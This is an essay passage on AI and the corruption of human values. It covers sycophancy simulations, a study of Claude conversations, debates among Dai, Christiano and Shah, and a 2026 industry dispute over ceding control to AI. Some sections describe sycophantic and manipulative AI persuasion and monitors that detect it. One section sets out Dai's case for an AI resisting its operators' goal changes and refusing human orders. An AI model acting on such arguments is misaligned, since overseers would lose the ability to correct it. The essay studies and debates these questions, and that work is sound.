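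In the simulation, a user starts out undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability that matches her current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of favoring the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so it reports evidence for the false belief 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful one reports whichever piece best supports what she just said. If she has voiced the false belief, it can find real evidence for it unless both pieces favor the truth, so she hears support for it with probability

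$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

The user reasons perfectly except that she thinks the chatbot is impartial. Each report for the false belief therefore multiplies the odds she gives it by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Twelve more reports for it than against it will take her from 50% confidence to over 99%. As her confidence grows, she voices the false belief more often and hears more evidence for it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 of these conversations for each level of sycophancy. Making the chatbot truthful reduced the share of users who became 99% sure of the false belief, but sycophancy still raised that share. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. Among warned users, a truthful sycophantic chatbot misled more people than one that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than invention.

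The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real people, who can also ask a friend or look something up. The simulation concerns facts, and moral questions may be even more vulnerable to this kind of selection because there are often good reasons on both sides. Every reason the teacher's AI assistant gives her to spend less time with her family could be a good one, and it could still mislead her by leaving out the good reasons to spend more.

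### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to see how people use AI for such questions. The conversations were with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, act against their own values, or make "inauthentic" value judgments, meaning ones that don't fit those values.

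The study illustrates an inauthentic judgment with a man deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. He knows the facts and cares about the forest, but a conversation with an AI pressures him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. This is close to value corruption, but the study judges authenticity by whether a judgment fits the person's own values, so a judgment that fits values that were bad to begin with would not count as inauthentic.

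A transcript seldom shows someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for harm. For value judgments, they looked at how far users handed their moral decisions over to the AI. A severe case would be a user who says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. Severe potential for harm to the user's value judgments or actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm. In the conversations flagged for value judgments, people typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the AI gave a confident verdict, such as calling the partner "toxic". Users rarely pushed back.

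In a separate analysis of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held whether the potential harm was a false belief, an inauthentic judgment or an action against the user's values. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. They were lower when there were signs that either of the other two harms had actually occurred, but those signs often included regret, so the users had already noticed something was wrong.

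Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting answers for approval, in an experiment much like picking the teacher's best argument. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgment and generated 32 answers to each. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones, then picked the best. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. This is some evidence against the worst fears about selection, but the prompts were artificial, the grading was noisy, and a test with 32 answers is weak evidence about what would happen with a million.

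The researchers detected no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which someone's value judgments had actually become inauthentic. They could have detected one only if the person recognized it and said so in the same conversation. They would have missed a woman who left her husband on an AI's advice and regretted it two years later. They would also have missed a woman whose values had changed so thoroughly that she never regretted leaving, which is the case that would most worry Dai.

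Observation also can't show what would have happened without the AI. Some of these users might have asked a sister or read a horoscope and received an equally confident verdict. The severity ratings are rough. Another Claude model assigned them, and more than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. The study is good evidence that many people ask AI to judge their lives and like the result, but it doesn't show whether their values change.

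### Why defense may be harder than attack

Developers can collect millions of thumbs-up ratings, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a chatbot has helped people think well. As Dai and Christiano pointed out, this difference favors manipulators, who only need to check whether someone has been persuaded. Anyone trying to protect people also has to decide what counts as manipulation.

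Christiano nonetheless thinks the two sides are more evenly matched than Dai does. In his view, recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the one it predicts will mislead Paul most, an equally capable AI working for Paul can make the same prediction and warn him.

Dai replied with a harder case, in which someone tells an AI to talk with Paul in their name until he adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI could imitate an ordinary conversation about right and wrong, and its argument could contain a philosophical error that neither Paul nor his own AI knows how to detect.

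Christiano answered that the pattern would eventually reveal the attacker. Suppose an honest friend's messages push Paul toward the ideology by amounts that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker's AI always drafts ten such messages and sends the most effective, the average push is 1.54. Four of these messages add up to about 6.2, a total that four honest messages would reach only about once in a thousand tries.

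But this works only if Paul's AI knows that honest messages would average 0. If there are good reasons to adopt the ideology, an honest friend would also keep pushing him toward it. Christiano conceded that the defender is at a disadvantage because it sees only the message that was sent, not the other drafts. An assistant that is trying to help can avoid putting its user at this disadvantage. The teacher's assistant, for example, could keep the arguments it rejected and show her the best one for the other side.

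Filtering suspicious messages can also suppress honest changes of mind. Dai imagined an AI that models what a friend would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that someone has manipulated the friend. If the friend had honestly changed his mind, his messages might be blocked, or he might keep quiet to avoid suspicion. Moral progress would then depend on which views the filters predicted people would hold.

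Filtering is also easier for people with simple, fixed values, whom Dai expected to be less exposed to manipulation. If a man is certain that only his religion's commandments matter, his AI can treat any message likely to weaken that belief as an attack. The teacher isn't sure what she owes her family and wants to hear good arguments, so her AI can't block everything that might change her mind. Dai worried that people with simple values would keep this advantage even if rival AIs agreed to merge instead of fighting, because the terms would probably reflect how strong each side had been beforehand. The teacher could protect herself completely by refusing to listen to anyone, but then nobody could help her find out if she was wrong.

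## Whether the argument proves too much

In 1789 British abolitionists printed thousands of copies of a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people lying side by side on its decks. They wanted to shock readers who had never seen such a ship. If unfamiliar experiences and carefully designed persuasion make people's values untrustworthy, then the abolition of slavery seems suspect, and so does much of what people learn from education, travel, philosophy and prosperity.

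The economist Robin Hanson has raised this kind of objection to a related argument. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that this reasoning proves "way too much", because it applies equally to any descendants who change, including human ones. He is quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* comparing fears about AI to fears of letting in too many immigrants or letting young people question inherited traditions. The objection has four versions when applied to Dai's argument about human values.

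### If all moral change is suspect

The broadest version of the objection is that people formed most of their moral views in conditions that were once new to someone, so if judgments fail in new conditions, nobody should ever have changed their mind.

But an unreliable judgment can still be right. If a traveler's reaction to a foreign custom is unreliable, she should check it by talking to people who live with the custom. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better, and it doesn't assume from the start which norms are better. People can learn by reducing their biases or through "experiments in living", in which they try a different way of life and see how it goes.

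Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that these experiments correct biases better when everyone affected can take part. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labor, and freed people's disputes over its terms helped shape how their societies understood freedom. Some readers may have begun to change their minds because of the *Brookes* diagram, but they didn't have to rely on it forever.

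Researchers who look for harmful AI influence need a similar distinction. Sharma and colleagues didn't count a changed value judgment as distorted if it followed naturally from correcting a factual mistake, or if the user had thought it over and felt that the new view was authentically their own. That feeling is weak evidence, since the cult recruit has it too. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists, among the questions it can't answer, how to tell healthy value development from drift or manipulation. Dai can therefore accept that much moral change is good, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which changes are.

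### If the argument undermines itself

The belief that corruption would be bad is itself a value judgment. If human values are untrustworthy, it's hard to see why anyone should trust this one.

Philosophers have met this problem in *debunking arguments*, which try to undermine a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution favored moral attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, she argued, the two would match only by a remarkable coincidence. Katia Vavova replied in 2014 that we can't show that people are probably wrong about morality without some idea of what is right. If we set aside every moral belief at once, we can't tell whether evolution pushed us toward the truth or away from it.

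Vavova's reply would defeat the claim that all human values are untrustworthy, but Dai claims only that they fail outside familiar conditions. A woman who knows she makes bad promises when exhausted can decide, while rested, not to sign anything late at night.

She has been exhausted before, though, and nobody has lived with superhuman AI, so Dai's prediction is itself a judgment about unfamiliar conditions. One critic imagined someone from a thousand years ago warning that the great danger of the future was the corruption of honor, and asked how Dai's warning was different. The critic answered that we would have to explain our concepts far more clearly than that person could have. Since people still dispute how to define corruption, the objection is a good reason for modest confidence. It matters less for specific mechanisms, such as a recommender system that earns more by changing its users'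 tastes, because we can describe them without a complete theory of corruption.

### If present values are no better

Power, propaganda and accident helped produce the values people hold now. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. If these origins make a value suspect, an AI has no obvious reason to protect present values from new influences.

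This is a good objection to treating present values as the standard, which Dai doesn't do. Dai worried that people's moral development might not keep up with their power, which assumes that their values still need to develop. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider what debunking arguments mean for AI and favor a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views would influence decisions.

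Protecting present values too faithfully can also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a user with values $V$ and an assistant with a picture of them, $M$. At each step, $M$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward $V$. The user's values move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward $M$, because she trusts the assistant, and a fraction $w$ toward $E$, the values that would best suit her circumstances. Suppose $E$ changes at a steady speed $v$, and ignore her friends' influence and random changes. The gap between her values and the ones that would suit her then settles at

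$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without the assistant, the gap is $v/w$. With it, the gap is four times as large if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, because the assistant keeps pulling her back toward what she used to value. In the model, people also keep using an assistant that matches them even when both have fallen behind the world. It's a large assumption that circumstances determine which values are best, but without it an assistant might still hold back changes its user had good reason to make.

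### If someone has to decide who is corrupted

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated the wish to reform society as a symptom. A theory of corrupted values could give a government or an AI company a similar excuse to silence its critics.

In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson raises a related fear about plans to ensure that every powerful AI has approved values. He points out that people teach values to children but are often revolted by brainwashing so extreme that the children can no longer question what they learned. He calls the global control such plans would need "value totalitarianism", though he concedes that it deserves consideration.

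Some of Dai's comments make this fear more reasonable. Dai might accept manipulating people whose values are very likely wrong, such as those who only want to maximize the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to do the same to Dai. Dai also thought that not caring about value corruption was probably an error, and that helping other people's AIs correct it would benefit everyone, though the people being corrected might disagree.

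The best answer is that Dai's argument applies to censors too. If power distorts judgment, an official with the power to decide which citizens are corrupt is especially at risk of misjudging them, and the critics he silences are the people most likely to point out his mistakes. According to *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, and censorship could easily prevent legitimate ones. A rule could also restrict only the persuader. For example, it could forbid companies to reward an assistant for changing users' moral views, while leaving everyone free to read and discuss anything. Someone would still have to enforce the rule, so the risk of abuse would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

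### What makes an influence dangerous

Dai's argument is most plausible as a claim about degree. An influence seems more dangerous if it works quickly, if someone has optimized it to affect a particular person, if it removes the feedback that could correct her, and if its effects are hard to reverse. Here is how four cases compare:

| Influence | Speed | Aimed at one person? | Correcting feedback | Ease of reversal |
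|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Decades or more | No | Rival authors can reply | Readers can change their minds, but the technology stays |
| University education | A few years | Partly | Other teachers, students and books | Graduates can revise their views but can't easily unlearn facts |
| Totalitarian schooling | Ten years or so | Mostly not | The state suppresses it | Hard while the regime lasts |
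| A year of talking with a highly persuasive AI | Months | Yes, in every reply | Depends on who else the person talks to | Unknown |

Hanson doubts that speed matters. He thinks human culture already changes values fairly fast, and asks why anyone should count years rather than how much people experience in them. One reply in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* is that AI makes changing values an urgent problem by speeding everything up, even though the problem isn't specific to AI.

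A simple calculation shows when Hanson would be right. If people have $n$ chances to notice a mistaken value, and notice it with probability $p$ each time, the chance that they never notice is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is 11% after ten chances but 64% after two. If AI sped up the checks as much as the changes, $n$ would stay the same and speed wouldn't matter, but some checks can't go much faster. A man might adopt a new view of marriage in a week and need years to find out how it affects his own marriage.

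Speed and personal targeting don't explain what is wrong with totalitarian schooling, which is slow and teaches everyone much the same thing. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic decades later than those born before or after. The effect was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so the schools seem to have worked best where they built on existing prejudice. A pupil in Nazi Germany would have struggled to find anyone who could safely tell her that her teachers were wrong.

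The printing press looks fairly safe by these standards, but it also helped spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century witch-hunting manual. Readers could compare the manual with other books, but courts still executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft over the following centuries. Open discussion makes it possible to correct errors, but the correction can take a very long time.

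Some good influences look dangerous. A therapist may work in private, study one patient closely and try to change how she sees her life within months. University education is hard to reverse because a student who learns about a famine can't choose to forget it. Being unable to return to an earlier view is a problem only if she can no longer revise the new one.

In theory, the year of conversation with a persuasive AI has the most worrying combination of features, but nobody has tested it. Teng and colleagues followed their participants for about two weeks and say that studies over months or years are still needed. Kalla's eight-week experiment found very little effect on political views. Much would depend on the rest of the person's life. A very persuasive AI is probably less dangerous to someone who still argues with friends and family than a less persuasive one is to someone who has stopped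 speaking to anyone else.

### What past moral change can show

Most people now approve of women's equality and the abolition of slavery, though both were once radical. But Forethought points out that the same processes that produced modern values also shaped us, so it's no surprise that we prefer those values to older ones.

Even aimless change would look like progress. Suppose a society's values take a random step of average squared length $s^2$ each century, with no step affecting the next. The average squared distance between its values in century $t$ and its values in a later century $T$ is

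$$(T-t)s^2$$

This shrinks as $t$ approaches $T$, so people in any century $T$ would look back and see values moving steadily closer to their own.

The writer Holden Karnofsky agrees in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that values don't necessarily improve with time. He uses "progress" to mean changes a person endorses for some good reason, such as better knowledge. This definition doesn't count every change as progress, but a person's upbringing may also affect which reasons seem good to them.

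Sauer gives a stronger answer in *Moral Teleology* (2023). If a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior. But if some players had objected to the rules of chess, tried a few rules from poker, and kept the ones that suited more people, they would have learned something. Sauer thinks moral progress works like this, with new standards growing out of old ones. His historical examples include Magdeburg, a medieval German city whose law stopped holding fathers responsible for murders their sons committed. More than 80 cities directly copied its laws and institutions.

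However, gradual growth from older values isn't enough. Dai describes how filial piety, the duty to honor one's parents, became increasingly extreme in China, until people admired someone for cutting off some of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. People may have felt that each step was progress.

Abolition has better support, partly because people who had suffered under slavery took part in the argument. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789, the same year as the *Brookes* diagram. By Anderson's reasoning, we can trust the change more because those most affected helped bring it about. This reason doesn't depend on our liking the result. It isn't completely neutral, since it assumes that people who suffer a harm know something important about it, but that assumption is hard to deny.

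History is less reassuring about the future. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* says that most premodern people would have found the idea that all slavery is wrong almost incomprehensible. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, connects the rise of British abolitionism in the 1780s with the American Revolution and its aftermath. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Brown, argues that if abolition had been inevitable, lasting movements against slavery should have arisen more than once. Even if abolition depended on luck, it is no less justified, since people can discover something true by luck. But an AI that faithfully served the wishes of powerful Romans might have helped them preserve slavery.

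Forethought adds that many past reforms depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens on factory farms can't do that, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. Past moral progress is therefore weak evidence that people will correct their mistakes when the victims can't object.

A narrower version of Dai's argument survives these objections. A value deserves less trust if someone selected the influence behind it for its power to persuade, and if the person is losing contact with the people and experiences that could expose a mistake. Being new or suggested by a machine isn't enough to make a value suspect. By this standard, the retired teacher's new opinion about her family is less worrying than how rarely she sees her old friends.

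## Whose judgment AI should follow if human values are fragile

Suppose the retired teacher tells her assistant to cancel her yearly trip with her old friends. Two years ago she would have called it the best week of her year, but now she says it bores her. The assistant could follow what she wanted before it influenced her, what she says now, what she would conclude after thinking it over in better conditions, or its own view of what is good. Similarly, an AI that serves a whole society could follow people's present preferences, their actual later views, the views of idealized humans, or its own moral judgment. Dai's argument gives reasons to worry about all four options.

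### Keeping to present preferences

An AI that sticks to what people wanted before it influenced them has nothing to gain by changing their minds. It may also protect people from their own theories. A commenter in the 2018 discussion thought Dai was wrong to treat reflection as a safety mechanism, arguing that reflection is what runs out of control and that low-level instincts restrain it. Someone's theory of society might imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling that so much killing is wrong might stop them. The Khmer Rouge's plan for a classless farming society, which led to the deaths of more than 1.5 million Cambodians, shows what can happen when people override that feeling.

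Dai replied that gut instincts were trained on very narrow data, so people can't trust them on questions like whether to switch off a computer game whose creatures seem conscious. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but saw no remedy except learning to reflect better, perhaps with AI's help.

The commenter and Dai were thinking of different cases. People have a long history of killing one another, so horror at mass murder is a good reason to stop, whatever a theory implies, but they have no comparable history with digital creatures. Instincts can mislead people even in familiar situations. Disgust, for example, has helped to justify caste rules and bans on interracial marriage.

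The main danger of following present preferences is lock-in, fixing values so firmly that later reflection can't change them. In a later discussion with Christiano, Dai imagined people who try to protect themselves from a volatile world by giving an AI what they currently think are their values, or by asking their AIs to guard them against drift. If they can't tell drift from philosophical progress, they will block both. A British voter who did this in 1950 might still have an AI that defends prison sentences for gay men.

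### Following people as they change

Christiano would rather let people keep changing. He wants humanity to mature through steps that people approve of, while keeping enough control to act on whatever it later decides is right. He expects most people to prefer this to building an AI that reaches the right conclusions about everything, because this approach builds on the way things already work and wouldn't seriously offend many people.

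Following people's later views avoids lock-in, but it leaves their values open to corruption in all the ways that worry Dai. The teacher's boredom with her friends, for example, is a later view that her assistant helped produce. Dai feared that most people might lose the ability to reason toward philosophical truth, either because AI-powered persuasion had driven them crazy or because they relied on AI advisers that were extremely convincing but bad at philosophy.

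A small model shows when it's better to let values change than to fix them. Suppose a share $e$ of someone's values is mistaken. Over some period, she corrects each mistaken value with probability $c$ and loses each sound one with probability $d$. The share that is mistaken afterward is

$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)d$$

This is an improvement only if

$$e > \frac{d}{c+d}$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.1, she gains when more than a quarter of her values are mistaken. If persuasive AI raises $d$ to 0.3, she gains only when more than half of them are. But nobody can measure $e$. Someone who is certain of his values will set it at zero, and under the model he should then lock them in. The people most tempted to lock in their values may therefore be those who have examined them least.

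Shah hoped to make later views more reliable by training the humans who supervise AI. The AI would learn careful reasoning from them, and would consider whether people were ready for a new technology before providing it. Dai pointed out that this would work only if the supervisors also stopped everyone else from running an AI without the same training, and that so much power might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out. Christiano added that trained supervisors can teach an AI how to help but can't replace its users, because the AI still has to help ordinary people who haven't had the training get what they want.

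### Idealized humans

Dai suggested that an AI might ultimately answer to people who live in better conditions than ours. These people could be emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains) living with others in a familiar and supportive virtual world. Nobody outside could manipulate them or force strange experiences on them. As with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, the AI would follow what people would conclude rather than what they say now.

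Shah objected that it would often be better to trust the people who are in a situation. A sheltered person would probably never choose to be waterboarded, as Hitchens did, so they might never learn what he learned. Shah also mentioned charities, which critics often accuse of deciding from a distance what poor people need. The real world would be a distributional shift for anyone who had lived only in a safe one, so their judgments about it might fail for the same reason Dai distrusts ours.

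Christiano answered that an idealized person can choose the experiences she thinks best for reaching correct views, instead of having the ones that technology and competition happen to allow. Dai agreed that the difference is one of timing, since real people have to deal with strange new situations before they are ready and idealized people don't. Shah then withdrew the claim that real people deserve more trust.

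This is a good answer to the objection that idealized people would be ignorant, but it assumes they can tell when they are ready. Paul's vampire case suggests that they sometimes can't, however long they prepare.

Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, suggested that idealized people might conclude that they were probably living in a simulation, which could change how they behaved. Dai worried that they might selfishly favor themselves over the real people they were supposed to represent. Only the idealized people's surroundings would protect them, because, as another commenter pointed out, they would be no wiser than real people, and inaccurate copies could be less wise.

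### Carlsmith's argument that no idealization is privileged

Even if the copies were perfect, it would still be unclear which conditions count as ideal. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. He had been inclined to accept it, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values. In one of his examples, Alfred cares deeply about the happiness of his new puppy, not knowing that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way.

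The view works well for Alfred because he has made a mistake of fact. Carlsmith then imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors in logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. On this view, she should value only her own interests if her idealized self has read the book, and go on caring about other people if it hasn't. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would call it a revelation afterward.

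Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right idealization. One is to give the person all the facts, but the order in which she learns them might change the values she ends up with, just as who someone falls in love with can change which books they read and which friends they make. Facts also can't settle how she should weigh two things she values for their own sake.

A designer could instead use whatever method of reflection she favors today. But she may be torn between several methods, and if her current choice is final, nothing can show that it was a mistake. Asking which method her idealized self would favor is circular, because we would already need a method to idealize her. That test is also too easy to pass, since anyone who could brainwash her into caring only about paperclips could probably make her approve of the brainwashing too.

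A longer process doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might be better, and there is no natural place to stop. The more a mind improves, the harder it is for the original person to judge it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human could understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The giant version tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and he cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

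These problems matter most if there is no moral truth apart from what people value. If there is one, a good method of reflection is one that tends to find it, although we would still have to work out which methods do. Carlsmith also allows that many idealizations might agree, at least about some things. For example, hardly any version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. He recommends treating idealized selves as advisers with different amounts of authority, and accepting that the person still has to choose which to follow.

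Some people argue that deferring to reflection is a safe bet. If different methods all lead to the same conclusions, you gain by following them, and if they don't, every outcome is equally good and you lose nothing. One reader of the essay replied that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they care about. Let $p$ be the chance that the methods agree, $G$ what you gain if they do, and $L$ what you lose by your present standards if they don't. Deferring is worthwhile if

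$$pG > (1-p)L$$

The safe-bet argument assumes that $L$ is zero. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 and $G$ is 10. Someone with few firm convictions, for whom $L$ is 2, should defer, since 3 is more than 1.4. Someone with strong convictions, for whom $L$ might be 8, should not defer, since 3 is less than 5.6. An AI that put everyone through the same process of reflection would therefore ask much more of some people than of others.

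### Trusting the AI's own moral judgment

If people are so unreliable, an AI might do better to rely on its own judgment. Dai's first post raised the idea of shifting some power from people to AI, and in a later exchange with Dai, a commenter made a fuller case for letting AI settle the largest moral questions.

The commenter pointed out that presidents and company owners will make the decisions in a crisis, not the best philosophers working at their leisure. Claude arguably already has better values than those leaders and reasons better about philosophy. AI also thinks much faster, which could matter if the important decisions have to be made within months. If an AI does at least as well as the best human philosophers on familiar questions, the commenter saw no reason to expect it to do worse than they would on unfamiliar ones.

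The experiments on power give this argument some support, since many students who had just endorsed a fair rule broke it once they had the power to profit. But an AI's values also come from people, through human writing and ratings by users who often reward flattery. If human moral judgments are a narrow set of data, as Dai argues, then a system trained on them has the same gap, and its skill on familiar questions is weak evidence that it will judge unfamiliar ones well. Dai also noted that different AIs might give different people very different answers, and asked what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, tells Musk about philosophy.

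An AI's moral judgment is also hard to check, because there is no agreed set of correct moral answers to compare it with. People may also be unable to stop an AI that turns out to be wrong. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

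Shah doubted that AI could outdo thousands of years of human thought about what is good and get everything right. Dai replied that this thought is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could support, and that AI could be an improvement without being completely correct.

Dai proposes working out what people are doing when they do philosophy well, a subject called *metaphilosophy*. An AI that understood this could work out for itself what is good, so its designers wouldn't have to know the answer in advance. We trust a calculator with a sum nobody has done before because we understand the rules of arithmetic, but nobody understands the rules of good philosophical reasoning nearly as well, if there are any. Forethought has since interviewed Dai about whether people need to solve this problem before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the distant future.

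A critic thought Dai might be making the problem look harder than it is. Being uncertain about a question that has a right answer feels similar to being undecided between two incompatible ways of reasoning. If Dai is undecided, the solution is to pick one way of reasoning and teach it to AI. The critic would be content to have alignment researchers label the training data, since nearly all the prominent ones in that circle reason in the style the critic prefers. This is practical, but it would let one small, like-minded group settle humanity's philosophical disagreements.

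### When the AI should refuse correction

Many researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning it doesn't resist when its operators try to change it, restrict it or switch it off. Corrigibility protects people from an AI with bad values, but does much less to protect an AI with good values from bad operators.

In the 2018 discussion, Dai said that an AI serving idealized humans should protect itself from the real ones, because they might become corrupt at any time in ways it couldn't detect. For example, it should resist any attempt to change its ultimate goal. Its operators may try to change the goal because they have noticed a mistake in it, or because someone has manipulated them into wanting a worse one. Dai's AI would resist in both cases, while a corrigible AI would accept the change. To respond correctly each time, an AI would have to recognize corruption reliably, which nobody knows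 how to do.

The problem also arises when several AIs make an agreement. Dai imagined an AI that is far better at designing nuclear weapons than at anything else, in a world that hasn't yet invented them. If several countries had such an AI, they might all build weapons that none of them wanted to exist. The AIs could prevent this by agreeing not to develop the weapons, but Dai asked whether corrigibility would mean that any user could override the agreement. The agreement would offer little protection if users could override it, but the AIs would have to refuse human orders to uphold it against them.

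### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about these questions in late 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters say that once AI is clearly better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse it that power. They argue, for example, that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

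Executives at other AI companies had been defending human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it's good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person at a large AI company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and didn't want this, but preferred it to everyone dying.

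Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view about handing over tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

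He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing anything in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Their stated positions are close, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

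The comparison with self-driving cars is persuasive because everyone agrees that crashes are bad and anyone can count them. No similar count could show whether an AI was right about how to share out wealth or what the teacher owes her family. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks doesn't quite solve this, because many tasks include moral choices, such as when a hospital system decides which patient gets the only available liver.

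Human control wouldn't be enough to address Dai's worry either, because a government could approve every decision while its AI advisers shaped what its members wanted. People also can't do much more than approve a decision they don't understand, and Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will soon have no idea how finance, politics or science work.

### Combining the targets

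Since each target fails in a different way, a combination might do better than any one of them. In Dai's version, the AI's ultimate goal would refer to what idealized humans would conclude. At first the AI would have far too little computing power to model them, so its designers would tell it that learning from real people is a good way to serve the goal for now. If real people later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them. For this to work, the designers would need an acceptable definition of the idealized humans, which Carlsmith's argument suggests they can't simply discover. They would also need to get it right the first time, because the AI would resist later changes.

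Another combination keeps people in charge and uses the AI's moral judgment only as advice. Dai pointed out to Christiano that an AI able to reach the right conclusions about everything wouldn't have to impose them. But people would need a way to recognize good advice, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they often trust whichever adviser makes the most claims. Dai also noted that the people who most need the advice might not think to ask for it.

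Christiano would put off most moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change is over. This makes sense only if people avoid irreversible decisions in the meantime and can still trust one another when they resume deliberating.

The most modest combination would follow people's current wishes in most things and be stricter about changes they can't undo. In Shah's summary of Dai's first post, AI should help people work out what they care about before they make drastic changes, especially ones that would stop them from ever finding out. The summary's example is a paradise where everyone is always on drugs with no side effects and nobody is likely to ask whether this is what they wanted. Under this approach, the teacher's assistant would cancel a dinner when she asked. If she wanted to cut off her friends for good, it would remind her of what she used to say about them and suggest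 that she see them once more before deciding. The assistant would have to know which choices were irreversible, though, and many small choices, such as canceling dinners, can together end a friendship.

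## Protections that have been proposed

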